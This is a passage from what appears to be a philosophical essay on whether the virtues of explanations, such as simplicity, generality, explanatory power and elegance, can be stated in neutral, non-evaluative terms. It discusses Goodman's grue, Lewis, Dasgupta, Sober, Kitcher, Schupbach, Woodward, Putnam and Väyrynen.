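The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the best-known example of this dependence on language in the middle of the twentieth century. In Sober's version, an object is "grue" at a time if it is green and the time is before 2050, or if it is blue and the time is after 2050. An object is "bleen" if it is blue before 2050 or green after it. Now compare two hypotheses:

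1. All emeralds are green.
2. All emeralds are green until 2050 and blue after that.

The hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are green until 2050 and blue after that" both fit every emerald examined so far. The first looks simpler because it is shorter and involves no change. But someone who grew up with the words "grue" (green until 2050 and blue after that) and "bleen" (blue until 2050 and green after that) would express the first as "all emeralds are grue until 2050 and bleen after that" and the second as "all emeralds are grue". For that speaker, the second hypothesis is shorter and the first involves a change.

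"Green" and "blue" have simple definitions in terms of "grue" and "bleen", and vice versa. "Grue" may seem artificial because its definition contains a date, but a speaker who starts with "grue" and "bleen" can define "green" as "grue before 2050 and bleen after it", which also contains a date.

The theorem about universal computers doesn't help here, because it guarantees only that the two speakers' measures differ by no more than the length of a translation. In this case the translation is a definition of "grue" or "green", and its length is about the same as the difference in length between the two hypotheses.

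Sober points out that a measure based on probability would not have this defect, because logically equivalent sentences must have the same probability in any language. But we would still have to explain why the green hypothesis is more probable than the grue one, and "because it is simpler" would be circular.

The problem affects whole theories as well as single predictions. David Lewis held that the laws of nature are the generalizations in the true system that best combines simplicity with strength, where strength is how much the system tells us about the world. Theodore Sider notes in *Accept no substitutes* that this theory is only a schema until someone chooses measures of simplicity and strength and a way of balancing them. Lewis also saw that the vocabulary had to be restricted. If F is a predicate that applies to everything in a world exactly like ours and to nothing in any other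 world, then "everything is F" is a very short theory that implies every truth about our world. Lewis excluded it by requiring that the competing theories use only words for what he called natural properties. These are the few basic properties that make things objectively alike and give them their causal powers. Mass might be one, but grue and F are not.

### Why natural words should be better

Lewis's restriction fixes the language in which simplicity is measured, but Shamik Dasgupta (2018), in *Realism and the Absence of Value*, asked why using words for natural properties should make a theory better. Lewis's followers believe that some properties are natural, and also that we ought to theorize in terms of them. Dasgupta argued that the second claim needs an explanation and that realists, who think the division into natural and unnatural properties is objective, can't provide one.

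Dasgupta's argument relies on how easily we can construct alternatives. Andrews (2023), in *Realism and the Value of Explanation*, illustrates it with "gratural" properties, grue-like counterparts of the natural ones. If realists reply that natural properties matter because they match the world's natural structure, someone can reply that gratural properties matter because they match its gratural structure. Calling properties "natural" therefore doesn't show that they matter, and Dasgupta demands that realists not use the name until they have shown that it marks "something that should guide our theorizing".

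Dasgupta himself thinks certain properties matter because we prefer them. Goodman similarly thought "green" was better than "grue" for making predictions because people have long used "green" to make them. Both views rest on facts about people that a historian could check.

Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, considers a quick reply to Dasgupta, adapted from Jonathan Schaffer, that scientists should look for simple generalizations about natural properties just because of what "should" means. Dasgupta can answer that another community might use "should" with a meaning on which scientists "should" look for simple generalizations about gratural properties. Schaffer's defender will say that this changes the subject. Sider thinks it does not yet do so, because if our claim is true only thanks to an arbitrary choice of meaning, it seems not to be objective.

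He therefore asks when a choice of meaning makes a claim less than objective. Some bars sell a sour-apple drink in a V-shaped glass and call it a martini. Whether it is a martini doesn't seem to be an objective matter, even if English usage settles it, because we could have used the word more strictly and it would have served the same purpose equally well. By contrast, suppose there is a single atom of lithium on Mars, and define "lithium-minus" as all lithium except that atom. If "lithium" had meant lithium-minus, "there is lithium on Mars" would have been false. But there is still objectively lithium on Mars, because lithium-minus is too unnatural a property for the alternative meaning to count.

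Sider applies the same test to "ought". He suggests that scientists ought to look for simple generalizations about natural properties partly because many such generalizations are true in our world, so the search tends to succeed. A rival "ought" could be defined with gratural properties, but it would be far less natural, so, like lithium-minus, it does not make our claim any less objective.

This reply uses naturalness to defend naturalness, as Sider recognizes. He aims to show that realists can consistently resist Dasgupta's argument, and does not expect to persuade Dasgupta. Andrews finds this too defensive and gives two other answers. First, the value of natural properties may be a basic fact that needs no explanation. Second, Dasgupta faces the same demand, because if realists must explain why natural properties should guide theories, he must explain why the properties we prefer should,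 and calling them "preferred" does not explain it.

Andrews's second answer seems right, and it matters for replacing "best" with "simplest". To rule out grue, the replacement has to be something like "simplest when stated in natural words" or "simplest when stated in our words". Either phrase might be neutral, but we would still have to explain why that kind of simplicity makes an explanation better, by saying that its value is basic, that it comes from our preferences, or that "ought" refers to a relation involving natural properties. Sider's version of the last answer is an identity claim like "water is H2O", and it has to deal with Horgan and Timmons's example of distant speakers who use evaluative words for something else. Sider accepts that if such speakers had an equally natural meaning for "ought", some claims about what we ought to believe would not be objective. He thinks realism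 could still be defended if every such meaning favored natural words.

### Different reasons in different cases

Sober doubts that simplicity has a single justification. He thinks it matters in some cases because the simpler hypothesis makes the evidence more probable, in others because the simpler hypothesis was more probable to begin with, and in others because simplicity reduces the risk of overfitting.

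He illustrates this with two students, Al and Beth, in a room overlooking a lake. At the same moment, each comes to believe that there is a sailboat with a red sail on the water. They are looking at either the same boat or two different ones. The first hypothesis seems simpler because it needs only one boat.

Suppose that one boat in ten has a red sail. Each student has a 0.9 chance of forming the belief when looking at a boat with a red sail, and a 0.1 chance when looking at any other boat. If they are looking at the same boat, the probability that both form the belief is

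0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.09

If they are looking at different boats, it is

(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1)² = 0.18² = 0.0324

So the simpler hypothesis makes the shared belief about 2.8 times as probable, but whether it is the more probable hypothesis also depends on the number of boats. If each student picks one of r boats at random, the chance that they pick the same one is 1/r. Sober shows that the one-boat hypothesis is then more probable only if 2.8 is greater than r − 1. That is true with three boats on the lake, but with ten the students were probably looking at different ones.

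Simplicity does not appear in this calculation. The number of boats matters only because it affects the probabilities, which depend on facts about eyesight, sails and how people look at lakes. The linking principle "simplicity makes this explanation better" then means something like "having one cause makes the evidence more probable", which is neutral. But this restatement covers only this case. If Sober is right that the reasons vary, no single neutral phrase will replace "simpler" wherever people use it as a term of approval.

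Giving simpler equations a higher prior probability is the least promising of these routes in curve-fitting. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed that simpler equations are more probable before we have any data. Karl Popper pointed out that LIN cannot be more probable than PAR without contradicting the laws of probability, because every straight line is also a PAR curve with c = 0. Requiring c to be nonzero in PAR avoids the contradiction, but then LIN is more probable only if c is more likely to be exactly 0 than not. Sober compares this with expecting a sharp dart, dropped on a line a mile long, to land exactly at the line's starting point.

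When two theories make all the same predictions, they fit new data equally well, so a concern about overfitting gives no reason to choose between them. Yet *The Simplicity of Physical Laws* (2022) describes how philosophers who believe in objective laws of nature rely on simplicity to eliminate complicated laws that would produce exactly the same observations as simpler ones. Sober has argued that the reason for preferring simplicity when predictions differ doesn't apply in this case, but he leaves open the possibility that simplicity is valuable here for its own sake. If it is, the linking principle can't be restated in neutral terms for this case, because simplicity serves no further aim.

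### What learning theory can justify

Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a rule that fits past data will also fit new data, may seem to offer the general justification that Sober doubts. Suppose that someone fixes a finite list of N hypotheses before seeing any data, and then tests them on n independent cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis on the list satisfies

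true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.070 for a list of 1,000 hypotheses and about 0.092 for a list of a million. A shorter list gives a better guarantee, because there are fewer chances for a bad hypothesis to fit the data by luck.

This is a real argument for restricting the options, but the formula depends on the number of hypotheses and not their content, so a thousand bizarre hypotheses get the same guarantee as a thousand elegant ones. A related theorem does favor simpler hypotheses. It replaces ln N with a term proportional to each hypothesis's length in some language, so shorter hypotheses get better guarantees. But it holds for any suitable language chosen in advance, including one with "grue" in place of "green". The guarantees in the two languages are both correct, but they favor different hypotheses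 about emeralds.

The number of adjustable parameters also does not measure how restricted a family of curves is. The family y = sin(bx) has only one parameter, fewer than the two of a straight line. But with a suitably large b, the curve passes as close as we like to almost any set of data points with heights between −1 and 1.

Tom Sterkenburg's *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2024) argues from results of this kind that learning theory gives us a reason to prefer simpler classes of hypotheses, because we have better guarantees for learning with them. But the guarantees ensure only that we will do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the class, which may be poor. We therefore need prior knowledge to tell us whether a simple class contains anything good. So simplicity is a means to an end, and its usefulness depends on facts about the subject that learning theory does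 not supply.

### Simplicity in philosophy

Philosophers also appeal to simplicity. In the dispute about moral facts, sceptics who say that we can explain everything we observe without such facts usually add that a theory without them is simpler and therefore better. In a 2015 book, Sober counted this argument among the many philosophical appeals to simplicity that, in his view, don't match the justified ones in science. Michael Huemer reached a similar conclusion in 2009 about other examples, such as the argument that the mind is physical because a theory with only physical things is simpler. He thought none of the reasons for valuing simplicity in science extends naturally to such cases, and that in typical philosophical contexts "ontological simplicity has no evidential value".

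If they are right, the sceptic would need a separate defense of the preference for simplicity. We may not need moral facts to explain our observations, but concluding that there are none relies on that preference.

Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, replies that Sober and Huemer looked only at theories about what exists. Philosophers also try to state the rules behind a practice, as when they analyze what counts as knowledge. Lange argues that simplicity can be evidence in this work for the same reasons as in science.

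Lange begins with an example of Sober's in which two students hand in papers that match word for word. The hypothesis that they worked together is simpler than the hypothesis that they worked separately, and it makes the match far more probable. Lange finds the same pattern in Quine's argument against a sharp distinction between analytic truths, which are true by meaning, and other truths. Some beliefs can properly end a chain of "why do you believe that?" questions, including beliefs about basic analytic truths and beliefs such as "there have been black dogs". Carnap thought that the two groups get this status in entirely different ways, while Quine thought that both get it through their central place in everything else we believe. The status is so specific that it would be a coincidence if two separate sources had produced it, which gives Quine's simpler account some support.

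Lange also has a doubt about this kind of argument, in science as well as philosophy. Consider the hypothesis that the students worked separately *and happened to write the same words*. It makes the match certain, so it predicts the match as well as the hypothesis that they worked together, but it still seems less simple. Huemer answers that such a hypothesis was much less probable to begin with. Lange replies that this explains why we should reject it, but not why the evidence supports the simpler hypothesis more strongly.

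Lange therefore also argues from experience. People have often found that similar features of different things have a single explanation. Physicists had separate explanations for the current that arises when a magnet moves past a conductor and when a conductor moves past a magnet, until Einstein gave one explanation for both in 1905. Leibniz noticed in 1695 that the formula for expanding (f + g)ⁿ looks like the formula for differentiating a product n times, and mathematicians later found that both follow from one theorem in algebra. Lange takes such successes as evidence that other specific similarities will also turn out to have a single explanation.

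Lange accepts that the strength of this evidence depends on the subject. He cites Wesley Salmon's remark that in anthropology and sociology a very simple hypothesis may be implausible because it is probably an oversimplification. So his reply doesn't restore a general rule in favor of simplicity, and it doesn't answer the sceptic's argument about moral facts, since that argument concerns what exists. Lange suspects that simplicity will prove relevant there too, because otherwise our best account of our practices could conflict with our best account of the world. This gives us a reason to hope for a justification without supplying one.

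His other main example is the theory that all varieties of scientific explanation get their explanatory power from one source. Lange lists eleven varieties that philosophers have proposed, including causal, statistical and mathematical explanations. A theory with one source would be simpler than a theory with several, but Lange gives this less weight than the simplicity of Quine's account, because explanatory power is a less specific feature and there is more variety to unify. Likewise, a single neutral formula for what makes explanations better would be simpler than a different standard for each kind, but that is only a weak reason to expect that such a formula exists.

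## Generality and explanatory power

Theft is a more general explanation of the scene at the driver's car than a stray ball, because it also explains the missing bag. This kind of generality is breadth, the number of different phenomena an explanation covers. People also call an explanation general when it is abstract, meaning that it leaves out detail, as when an insurer records "theft from a vehicle" and omits the color of the bag. An explanation can have one without the other. If a detective shows that a single gang broke into forty cars, and lists every date, street and tool, the explanation is broad but not abstract.

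### Breadth and abstraction

Christopher Clarke, in *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*, divides these ideas further by distinguishing four ways in which an explanation can be more or less abstract. He uses "abstract" in a wide sense that includes breadth. His main example is a woman called Eve, who hallucinates after taking mescaline. The dose that causes hallucinations depends on a mammal's species, sex and weight, and for Eve it is 1,000 milligrams.

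| | More abstract | Less abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Range of individuals | A rule about all mammals | A rule about humans |
| Range of conditions | A rule about every dose | A rule about doses of 0–1 mg and 5,000–5,001 mg only |
| Logical modesty | "Eve took over 1,000 mg" | "Eve took exactly 2,500 mg" |
| Transparency | Q > W | (√Q + √W)(√Q − √W) > 0 |

One claim is logically weaker than another if the second entails the first but the first does not entail the second. The two formulas explain why a heated gas gained energy, where Q is the heat the gas received and W is the work it did pushing a piston. They are equivalent, but most people can see at a glance what the shorter one implies.

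Clarke points out that we can change any one of these features without changing the others. A rule restricted to humans, for instance, can still cover every dose. So an explanation that seems more general may be so in only some of these ways. Clarke imagines two epidemiologists who explain why over a million people carried herpes in 1990. The first traces a million separate chains of infection. The second uses an equation that links the number of carriers in one year to the number in the next, given the society's disapproval of condoms and its pattern of sexual relationships. Clarke denies that the equation has a wider range, though it looks more general, because it is about populations and the first epidemiologist's rule is about people, so neither range includes the other. The second explanation is more abstract only because it leaves the carriers unnamed and is easier to follow.

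Leaving out detail can also add information. Suppose someone explains that Eve hallucinated because she took over 1,000 mg of a drug and is a lawyer. Both facts are true, but by mentioning her job the speaker falsely implies that it made a difference. A speaker who gives her dose as exactly 2,500 mg implies only that she would have hallucinated at that dose and not without the drug, while one who says "over 1,000 mg" also conveys where the threshold lies.

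A rule about all mammals can help us understand the hallucinations of a monkey called Mojo as well as Eve's. Clarke calls this an extrinsic virtue because the benefit concerns other cases, whereas an intrinsic virtue improves our understanding of the case we started with. A rule does not obviously explain Eve's hallucinations any better just because it also applies to Mojo. To defend the claim that it does, we would need a linking principle, such as that we understand an event better when we see it as part of a wider pattern. There is a stronger case for a rule that covers a wide range of doses, since it lets us work out what would have happened to Eve herself if she had taken less.

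All four features seem neutral. Transparency depends on the reader, since a perfect mathematician would gain nothing from the shorter formula. But psychologists could measure how easily people follow an explanation without judging how good it is. Anyone who wants to replace "better" with "more general" still has to choose one of the four and explain why it improves an explanation.

### Counting facts and patterns

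The idea that we understand things by fitting them into wider patterns is old, and in the 1970s philosophers tried to make it exact. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, asked what about a scientific explanation gives us understanding. He rejected the answer that it shows us the event was to be expected, because a falling barometer gives us good reason to expect a storm but doesn't help us understand why it occurred. He also rejected the answer that explanations relate strange things to familiar ones. Most people are familiar with refrigerators but have no idea how they work, and physicists explain the familiar reflection of light by the much less familiar behavior of electromagnetic waves.

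Friedman wanted an objective account, in which what counts as an explanation does not depend on the tastes of a scientist or a period. Some philosophers thought this impossible because understanding is a psychological state. Friedman replied that belief is psychological too, yet if certain evidence makes a belief rational for one person, that belief is rational for anyone with the same evidence.

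Michael Friedman proposed that scientists increase our understanding by reducing the number of independent facts that we have to accept without explanation. Physicists once had separate laws for how the pressure of a gas varies with its volume and temperature, how fast gases diffuse, and how much heat it takes to warm them. In the kinetic theory, all of these laws follow from the assumption that a gas consists of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics.

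Facts are hard to count, because joining three laws with "and" makes one sentence that entails all three but explains none of them. Friedman therefore counted only claims that are independently acceptable, meaning that grounds sufficient for accepting one could be insufficient for accepting the other. The joined sentence still counts as three claims, since each law has its own evidence.

This solution excludes too much. To explain why a gas cools when it expands and pushes a piston, a physicist uses both a law about gases and the conservation of energy. These have separate evidence, so they count as two facts, and on Friedman's original account they cannot jointly explain a single fact. Philosophers have since proposed changes that avoid this difficulty, but the notion of independent acceptability remains a problem. It also prevents the account from being a neutral definition, since "sufficient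 grounds" is the sort of epistemic term that Goldman excluded. We have to judge which evidence justifies which claims before we can count facts in Friedman's way.

Philip Kitcher criticized Friedman's account and, in *Explanatory Unification* (1981), proposed that we count patterns of argument instead. A pattern is an argument with blanks in it, together with instructions for filling them. One pattern from evolutionary biology runs roughly as follows: the common ancestors of two groups had a certain trait; the trait is heritable; nothing altered it along either line of descent; so members of both groups have it. A biologist can fill in "humans", "bats" and "five-fingered limbs", or thousands of other combinations. On Kitcher's view, the best set yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns, and an argument explains its conclusion if it follows a pattern in that set.

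Someone could win this competition too easily with a single pattern: "God wants it to be the case that ___. Whatever God wants happens. So ___." Any truth can fill the blanks. Kitcher excluded this pattern by requiring patterns to be stringent, which means that they must restrict what can go into the blanks. But then we have to compare sets of patterns by their number of conclusions, number of patterns and stringency, and the account gives no rule for weighing these against each other.

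Barnes, in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, raised a different objection, which he considered fatal. An argument and its reverse can have the same unifying power even when only one of them explains its conclusion. With Newton's laws, an astronomer can calculate where Mars will be next year from its position and velocity today, or calculate today's figures from next year's. The two calculations follow equally stringent patterns and give equally many conclusions, but the planet's future position does not explain its present one. If Barnes is right, we can't tell whether an argument explains anything just by counting the conclusions its pattern yields.

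### Hexed salt

A broad generalization can fail to explain any of the cases it covers. In Henry Kyburg's famous 1965 example, the explanation for why a sample of salt dissolved is that someone hexed it and all hexed salt dissolves. The generalization is true, and we can broaden it to include sugar and baking soda, which also dissolve when hexed. It then covers substances that "salt dissolves" does not, but "it dissolved because it was hexed" is still a much worse explanation than "it dissolved because it was salt".

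Kyburg was criticizing the leading theory of the time, Carl Hempel's covering-law model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel required an explanation to be a valid argument with true premises, including at least one law of nature that the argument needs. The argument about hexed salt appears to meet these conditions. Hempel's defenders could deny that "all hexed salt dissolves" is a law, but no account of what makes a generalization a law has won general acceptance. Hempel's contrast between laws and accidents does not obviously help. If every member of a certain school board is bald, that is an accident, but it is no accident that hexed salt dissolves, since any salt hexed tomorrow would dissolve too.

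The spell has the same problem as Eve's job, because mentioning it implies that the salt would not have dissolved otherwise. Salmon (1971) concluded that an explanation must cite what is relevant to an event, and that relevance matters more than high probability. Salt is certain to dissolve whether or not it is hexed, so the spell makes no difference to the probability.

### A formula for explanatory power

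Relevance of this kind is something we can calculate. Jonah Schupbach (2011), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanatory Power*, defends a measure that he and Jan Sprenger also published in a joint paper that year. Its subject is explanatory power, which they understand as the extent to which a hypothesis makes the evidence less surprising. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, the measure is

E = [P(h | e) − P(h | not-e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not-e)]

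E is 1 if the hypothesis guarantees the evidence, 0 if it makes no difference to the probability of the evidence, and −1 if it rules the evidence out.

Suppose that e is rain in a certain town today and h is the hypothesis that an area of low pressure arrived overnight. Let P(h) = 0.2, P(e | h) = 0.9 and P(e | not-h) = 0.3. Then:

1. The probability of rain is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.
2. P(h | e) = 0.18 / 0.42, or about 0.43.
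3. P(h | not-e) = 0.02 / 0.58, or about 0.03.
4. E is about 0.85.

The result is high because the hypothesis changes the odds of rain from less than even to nine to one.

Schupbach treats the measure E as an explication in Carnap's sense, an exact replacement for a vague everyday notion. He lists conditions that any measure of explanatory power should satisfy, for example that power increases with the relevance of the hypothesis to the evidence, and proves that E is the only formula that satisfies them all. Someone who rejects one of the conditions can therefore still reject E.

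He also compared the measure with people's judgments. Participants saw balls drawn from one of two urns with different contents and rated how well each hypothesis about the urn explained the draws. E came closer to the 520 ratings than the rival measures did. This is good evidence that E matches the way people judge explanations when the hypotheses differ only in how probable they make the evidence. But the experiment doesn't test nearly all the other virtues usually listed, because neither hypothesis is simpler, covers more kinds of fact or describes a mechanism that the other lacks.

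The formula contains no evaluative word, and for urns the probabilities are matters of fact. For most scientific hypotheses, the probabilities are harder to find. We can use a scientist's own degrees of confidence, which a psychologist could measure, but then the power of an explanation varies from one scientist to another. If we use the degrees of confidence that the evidence justifies, we face the same doubt about whether the definition is neutral as Heathwood does with "likely".

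E also depends on how common low pressure is. If P(h) were 0.8 and the other two figures stayed the same, E would drop from 0.85 to about 0.43, because rain would already have a probability of 0.78 before we considered the hypothesis, leaving little surprise to remove. This drop is reasonable if E measures surprise, but less reasonable if it measures how much we would understand if the hypothesis were true, since low pressure produces rain in the same way however often it occurs.

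### Explanations with the same probabilities

Friedman's barometer poses a more serious problem. Suppose the town's barometer falls when, and only when, low pressure arrives. "The barometer fell" then has the same probability as "low pressure arrived" and the same probabilistic relation to rain. Its E is therefore also 0.85, although a falling barometer does not make it rain. A defender can reply that the measure grades only hypotheses that already qualify as explanations. That restriction is sensible, but it means someone has to decide what counts as an explanation before using the formula.

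The measure has a similar difficulty with irrelevant detail. If Eve's job is unrelated to her dose and her hallucinations, then "she took over 1,000 mg and is a lawyer" has the same E as "she took over 1,000 mg". The spell on the salt correctly scores 0 on its own, but "it was salt and someone had hexed it" scores as well as "it was salt". So the formula does not penalise the faults that Clarke's account of abstraction explains.

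Philosophers who agree on all the probabilities can still disagree about how good an explanation is. Suppose physicists know the correct law for a radioactive atom, which gives it a 1 percent chance of decaying within an hour, and the atom decays in that time. Salmon and others held that an explanation which gives an event its correct probability can be as good when that probability is low as when it is high. On the measure E, a hypothesis that makes the decay more likely is more powerful, other things being equal.

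Lange argued in 2022 that no measure built only from such probabilities captures explanatory quality. His main example is the parallelogram law. If we draw two forces acting at a point as arrows that form adjacent sides of a parallelogram, the diagonal from that point represents their combined effect. Some physicists explained the law by the laws of motion. Others explained it by principles of statics, the study of forces in balance, and thought that it did not depend on how forces make things move. Lange argues that probabilities don't reflect the reasons these physicists gave for thinking one explanation better than another.

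Each proposed explanation entails the law, so E is 1 for all of them. A different formula would not help. If two hypotheses entail the evidence and start with the same probability, any measure built from probabilities involving just the evidence and one hypothesis gives them the same score, because those probabilities are the same for both. If the hypotheses start with different probabilities, such a measure can separate them, but only by how plausible they were to begin with.

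There are at least two replies. One is that E is meant to measure explanatory power, not overall quality, so other virtues can break the tie. This defends the measure, but it means E cannot replace "better explanation". The other is that hypotheses that tie on the parallelogram law may differ on other facts, so we should compare how well they explain all the evidence together. That may often settle which theory to prefer, but the physicists disagreed about which theory explained this law.

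### What would have been different

It would have rained even if someone had held the barometer's needle still, and the salt would have dissolved even if nobody had hexed it. In *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, James Woodward (2025) defends an account based on this idea, in which an explanation correctly describes how the thing explained would have been different if the factors it mentions had been different. "It was salt" meets this condition, since a sample of sand would not have dissolved. The account also gives explanations a direction, because changing where Mars is now would change where it will be next year, but we can't change where it is now by changing where it will be next year.

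Woodward argues that neither simplicity nor unification makes one explanation better than another. Suppose that people who drink a lot of coffee have more heart attacks than other people. Perhaps coffee causes heart attacks, or perhaps smokers tend to drink more coffee and smoking causes heart attacks. The coffee hypothesis is simpler, with two variables and one causal link rather than three variables and two links. Now suppose researchers find that smoking is responsible. Woodward thinks it would be odd to say that this explanation is correct but worse than the coffee explanation would have been. Either hypothesis, if true, would fully describe what the pattern depends on, so they are equally good.

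Woodward says the same about unification. If smoking and stress together produced the pattern, an explanation with both causes would be no worse than a more unified one with smoking alone. Scientists value unifying theories such as Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, but Woodward attributes this to the new what-if questions that scientists can answer correctly with them. In a 2024 draft of the paper, he adds that scientists disagree about the importance of unification. Many economists praise rational choice theory for unifying the social sciences, while many sociologists don't consider unification important.

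Kitcher would disagree about the example, since his account appears to favor the single cause. The two philosophers, like Keas and Mackonis on beauty, seem to disagree about what makes explanations good, not about what the words mean.

Woodward's account does allow some comparisons. General relativity answers all the what-if questions that Newton's theory of gravity answers, and more. Likewise, an account of a disease that includes the patient's immune system answers more than one that mentions only the infection. In such cases, he writes, we might judge the more informative explanation "more valuable *qua* explanation". He compares two explanations by asking whether one answers everything the other does and more. Counting the questions wouldn't work, because a single equation can answer infinitely many. This comparison gives no result when each explanation answers questions that the other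 doesn't.

By Woodward's test, theft is a better explanation than a ball alone because it also answers questions about the bag. But a ball together with a passer-by who reached in would account for both the window and the bag, so if true, it would be as good an explanation as theft. Woodward would tell the driver to look for evidence that rules one of them out, such as a ball under the seat. He calls this inference to the only explanation, and he denies that we have any reason to accept a hypothesis because it would explain the facts well.

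Woodward therefore draws the opposite conclusion from Elliott, who kept the list of features and dropped explanation. Woodward would keep explanation, as a goal that neither simplicity nor unification can replace, and drop the other features as measures of how good an explanation is. He argues that science cannot aim simply at truth, because many truths are of no interest, such as the exact positions of the fallen leaves in a Pittsburgh neighborhood on a certain afternoon. Scientists need a further goal to pick out the truths worth finding, and that goal can't be valuable only as a way of finding truths. He thinks explanation suits this role better than simplicity does, because we don't usually ask why an explanation of the dinosaurs' extinction is worth having, but when asked what is good about simple hypotheses, we look for a further benefit, such as ease of calculation.

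Woodward's standard for comparing explanations looks neutral. Whether hexed salt would have dissolved without the spell is a factual question, and so is whether one theory answers every what-if question that another answers. Someone with no interest in gravity could use the standard to compare Newton's theory with Einstein's. If the purpose of explaining is to show what depends on what, the principle that an explanation is better when it answers more of these questions is as plausible as the principle that a knife is better for chopping when its edge is narrower. Kitcher and Friedman would not accept that purpose, because they took the purpose of explaining to be unification.

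The claim that explanation is valuable in its own right is openly evaluative, and it is not enough for Woodward's purposes. A meteorologist with enough time could explain the position of every leaf in Pittsburgh by the wind, the shape of the leaf and the height of the branch, and could say where each would have landed if any of these had been different. The result would answer thousands of what-if questions correctly, but it would be no more interesting than a list of the leaves' positions. To prefer an explanation of the dinosaurs' extinction, we have to judge that some things are more worth explaining than others, and the number of questions answered does not settle that.

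## Elegance, and whether the names of the virtues are words of praise

Simplicity and generality have exact measures, even if people disagree about which to use. Elegance has no standard measure, and the word sounds like praise. If some names on the usual lists of virtues are words of praise, those lists do not replace "best" with neutral terms, even before anyone adds a linking principle.

English often has two words for nearly the same feature, one that describes it and one that criticizes it. A simplistic explanation is too simple for its subject, so "simplistic" contains a judgement that "simple" lacks. A general forecast and a vague one both leave out details, but "vague" is usually a complaint. An assumption that covers only one narrow case is specific, and a critic who thinks it serves only to rescue a theory will call it ad hoc. "Elegant" is praise and its opposite, "clumsy", is criticism,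 but there is no obvious neutral word for what an elegant explanation has and a clumsy one lacks. "Economical" comes close, but few people would call a bus elegant, even though it is an economical way to travel.

### Is simplicity itself a value?

"Elegant" and "clumsy" are thick terms, which seem to describe and rate at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the label to Bernard Williams, who used it in 1985 for concepts such as courage and cruelty. An act can be bad in many ways, but it is selfish only if the person doing it puts themselves first.

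Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (first published in 2002), argued that nobody can split such words into a neutral description and an attitude. He held that "cruel" means more than "causing great suffering" plus disapproval. Before anesthesia, surgeons caused great pain but were not normally cruel, and someone who corrupts a talented young person to ruin their gift may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. Putnam thought that to apply "cruel" with any discrimination, we have to be able to imagine the point of view of someone who cares about cruelty.

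Putnam also held that science depends on values of its own. Scientists choose between hypotheses partly by their simplicity, coherence and beauty, and he insisted that "coherence and simplicity and the like are values". He added that any check of whether these values lead to the truth must rely on them. Someone who counts how often the simpler theory turned out to be true must first decide which theories are true, and will use simplicity and coherence to do it. Putnam did not think this was a reason to give up these values.

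Putnam's circularity argument shows that we can't do without these standards, but it doesn't show that "simple" is a word of praise. We also can't check our eyesight without using our senses, and that doesn't make "red" a word of praise. Calling simplicity a value is also ambiguous. Librarians value silence, but "the reading room is silent" only describes the room. Similarly, scientists may value simplicity, but "this equation has two adjustable parameters" is still a neutral report. Putnam's claim about "cruel" does not seem true of that report, since a person who cares nothing for simplicity can count parameters as well as anyone.

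His argument is stronger for the overall judgement that one theory is simpler than another. He called simplicity "a whole bundle of different values", and someone has to decide which of them matters in a given case. McAllister makes a similar point in *The Simplicity of Theories* (1991) by separating the form of a theory's simplicity from its degree. Ernst Mach wanted theories with few kinds of material thing, while Einstein wanted few independent postulates, and a theory can have a high degree of one of these forms of simplicity and a low degree of the other. Copernicus's theory of the planets is simpler in that it uses only circles, which take half as many parameters to specify as ellipses, but Kepler's needs fewer figures for each planet.

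McAllister argued that once scientists have chosen a form of simplicity, the degree of simplicity is an empirical criterion. If two theories fit the data equally well, the one with more of that kind of simplicity is more likely to succeed in future tests. He thought that the choice of form was probably a quasi-aesthetic criterion, a matter of something like taste. To show otherwise, one would need a general argument that theories with few postulates, say, are more likely to be true than theories with few kinds of thing, or historical evidence that they have more often been right. McAllister saw little hope of finding such an argument. He suspected that the historical evidence would not turn up either, but admitted that nobody had done the research.

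He may have overstated the role of taste. In curve-fitting, Akaike's theorem gives anyone who wants accurate predictions a reason to count adjustable parameters. Where such a theorem is available, scientists can choose a form of simplicity because it serves an aim. Even when a scientist chooses a measure by taste, the measure itself may still be neutral.

### Is the praise part of the meaning?

Most philosophers who write about thick terms think the evaluation is part of the word's meaning. In *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), Väyrynen argued that general facts about conversation explain the evaluation better. On his view, people who call things lewd mostly disapprove of them, and everyone knows this, so listeners take the disapproval for granted even though "lewd" doesn't mean "bad in a certain way".

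One of his main arguments uses a test from linguistics, which Cline (2015) sets out in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*. "Anna regrets drinking instant coffee this morning" implies both that she feels bad about drinking it and that she drank it. "Anna doesn't regret drinking instant coffee this morning" no longer implies that she feels bad, but it still implies that she drank the coffee. An implication that survives negation in this way seems to be part of the background and not part of what the sentence asserts.

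People who see nothing good in sexual restraint are reluctant to say "Isolde is chaste", but they are also reluctant to say "Isolde isn't chaste" or to ask whether she is. The denial and the question still convey the approval, just as they do the coffee-drinking, so Väyrynen concludes that the approval is background too.

Critics have other explanations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brent Kyle thinks that people who reject the value behind "chaste" believe nothing is chaste, so they avoid any sentence that treats it as possible that Isolde is chaste. In *Thick Terms and Secondary Contents*, Felka and Franzén argue that several features of thick terms count against treating their evaluations as background, although the contempt in ethnic slurs may be background.

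Cline uses Väyrynen's view against realists such as Sayre-McCord, who cite explanations like "honesty engenders trust" as evidence for moral facts that don't reduce to neutral ones. If "honest" isn't evaluative in meaning, such an explanation may be true without involving any evaluative fact. A sceptic could use the same view to keep "elegant" on a neutral list of virtues. But the sceptic would still lack a neutral definition of it, because a thick term rarely has a neutral paraphrase that covers the same cases, whether or not the praise is part of its meaning.

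### A test for each word

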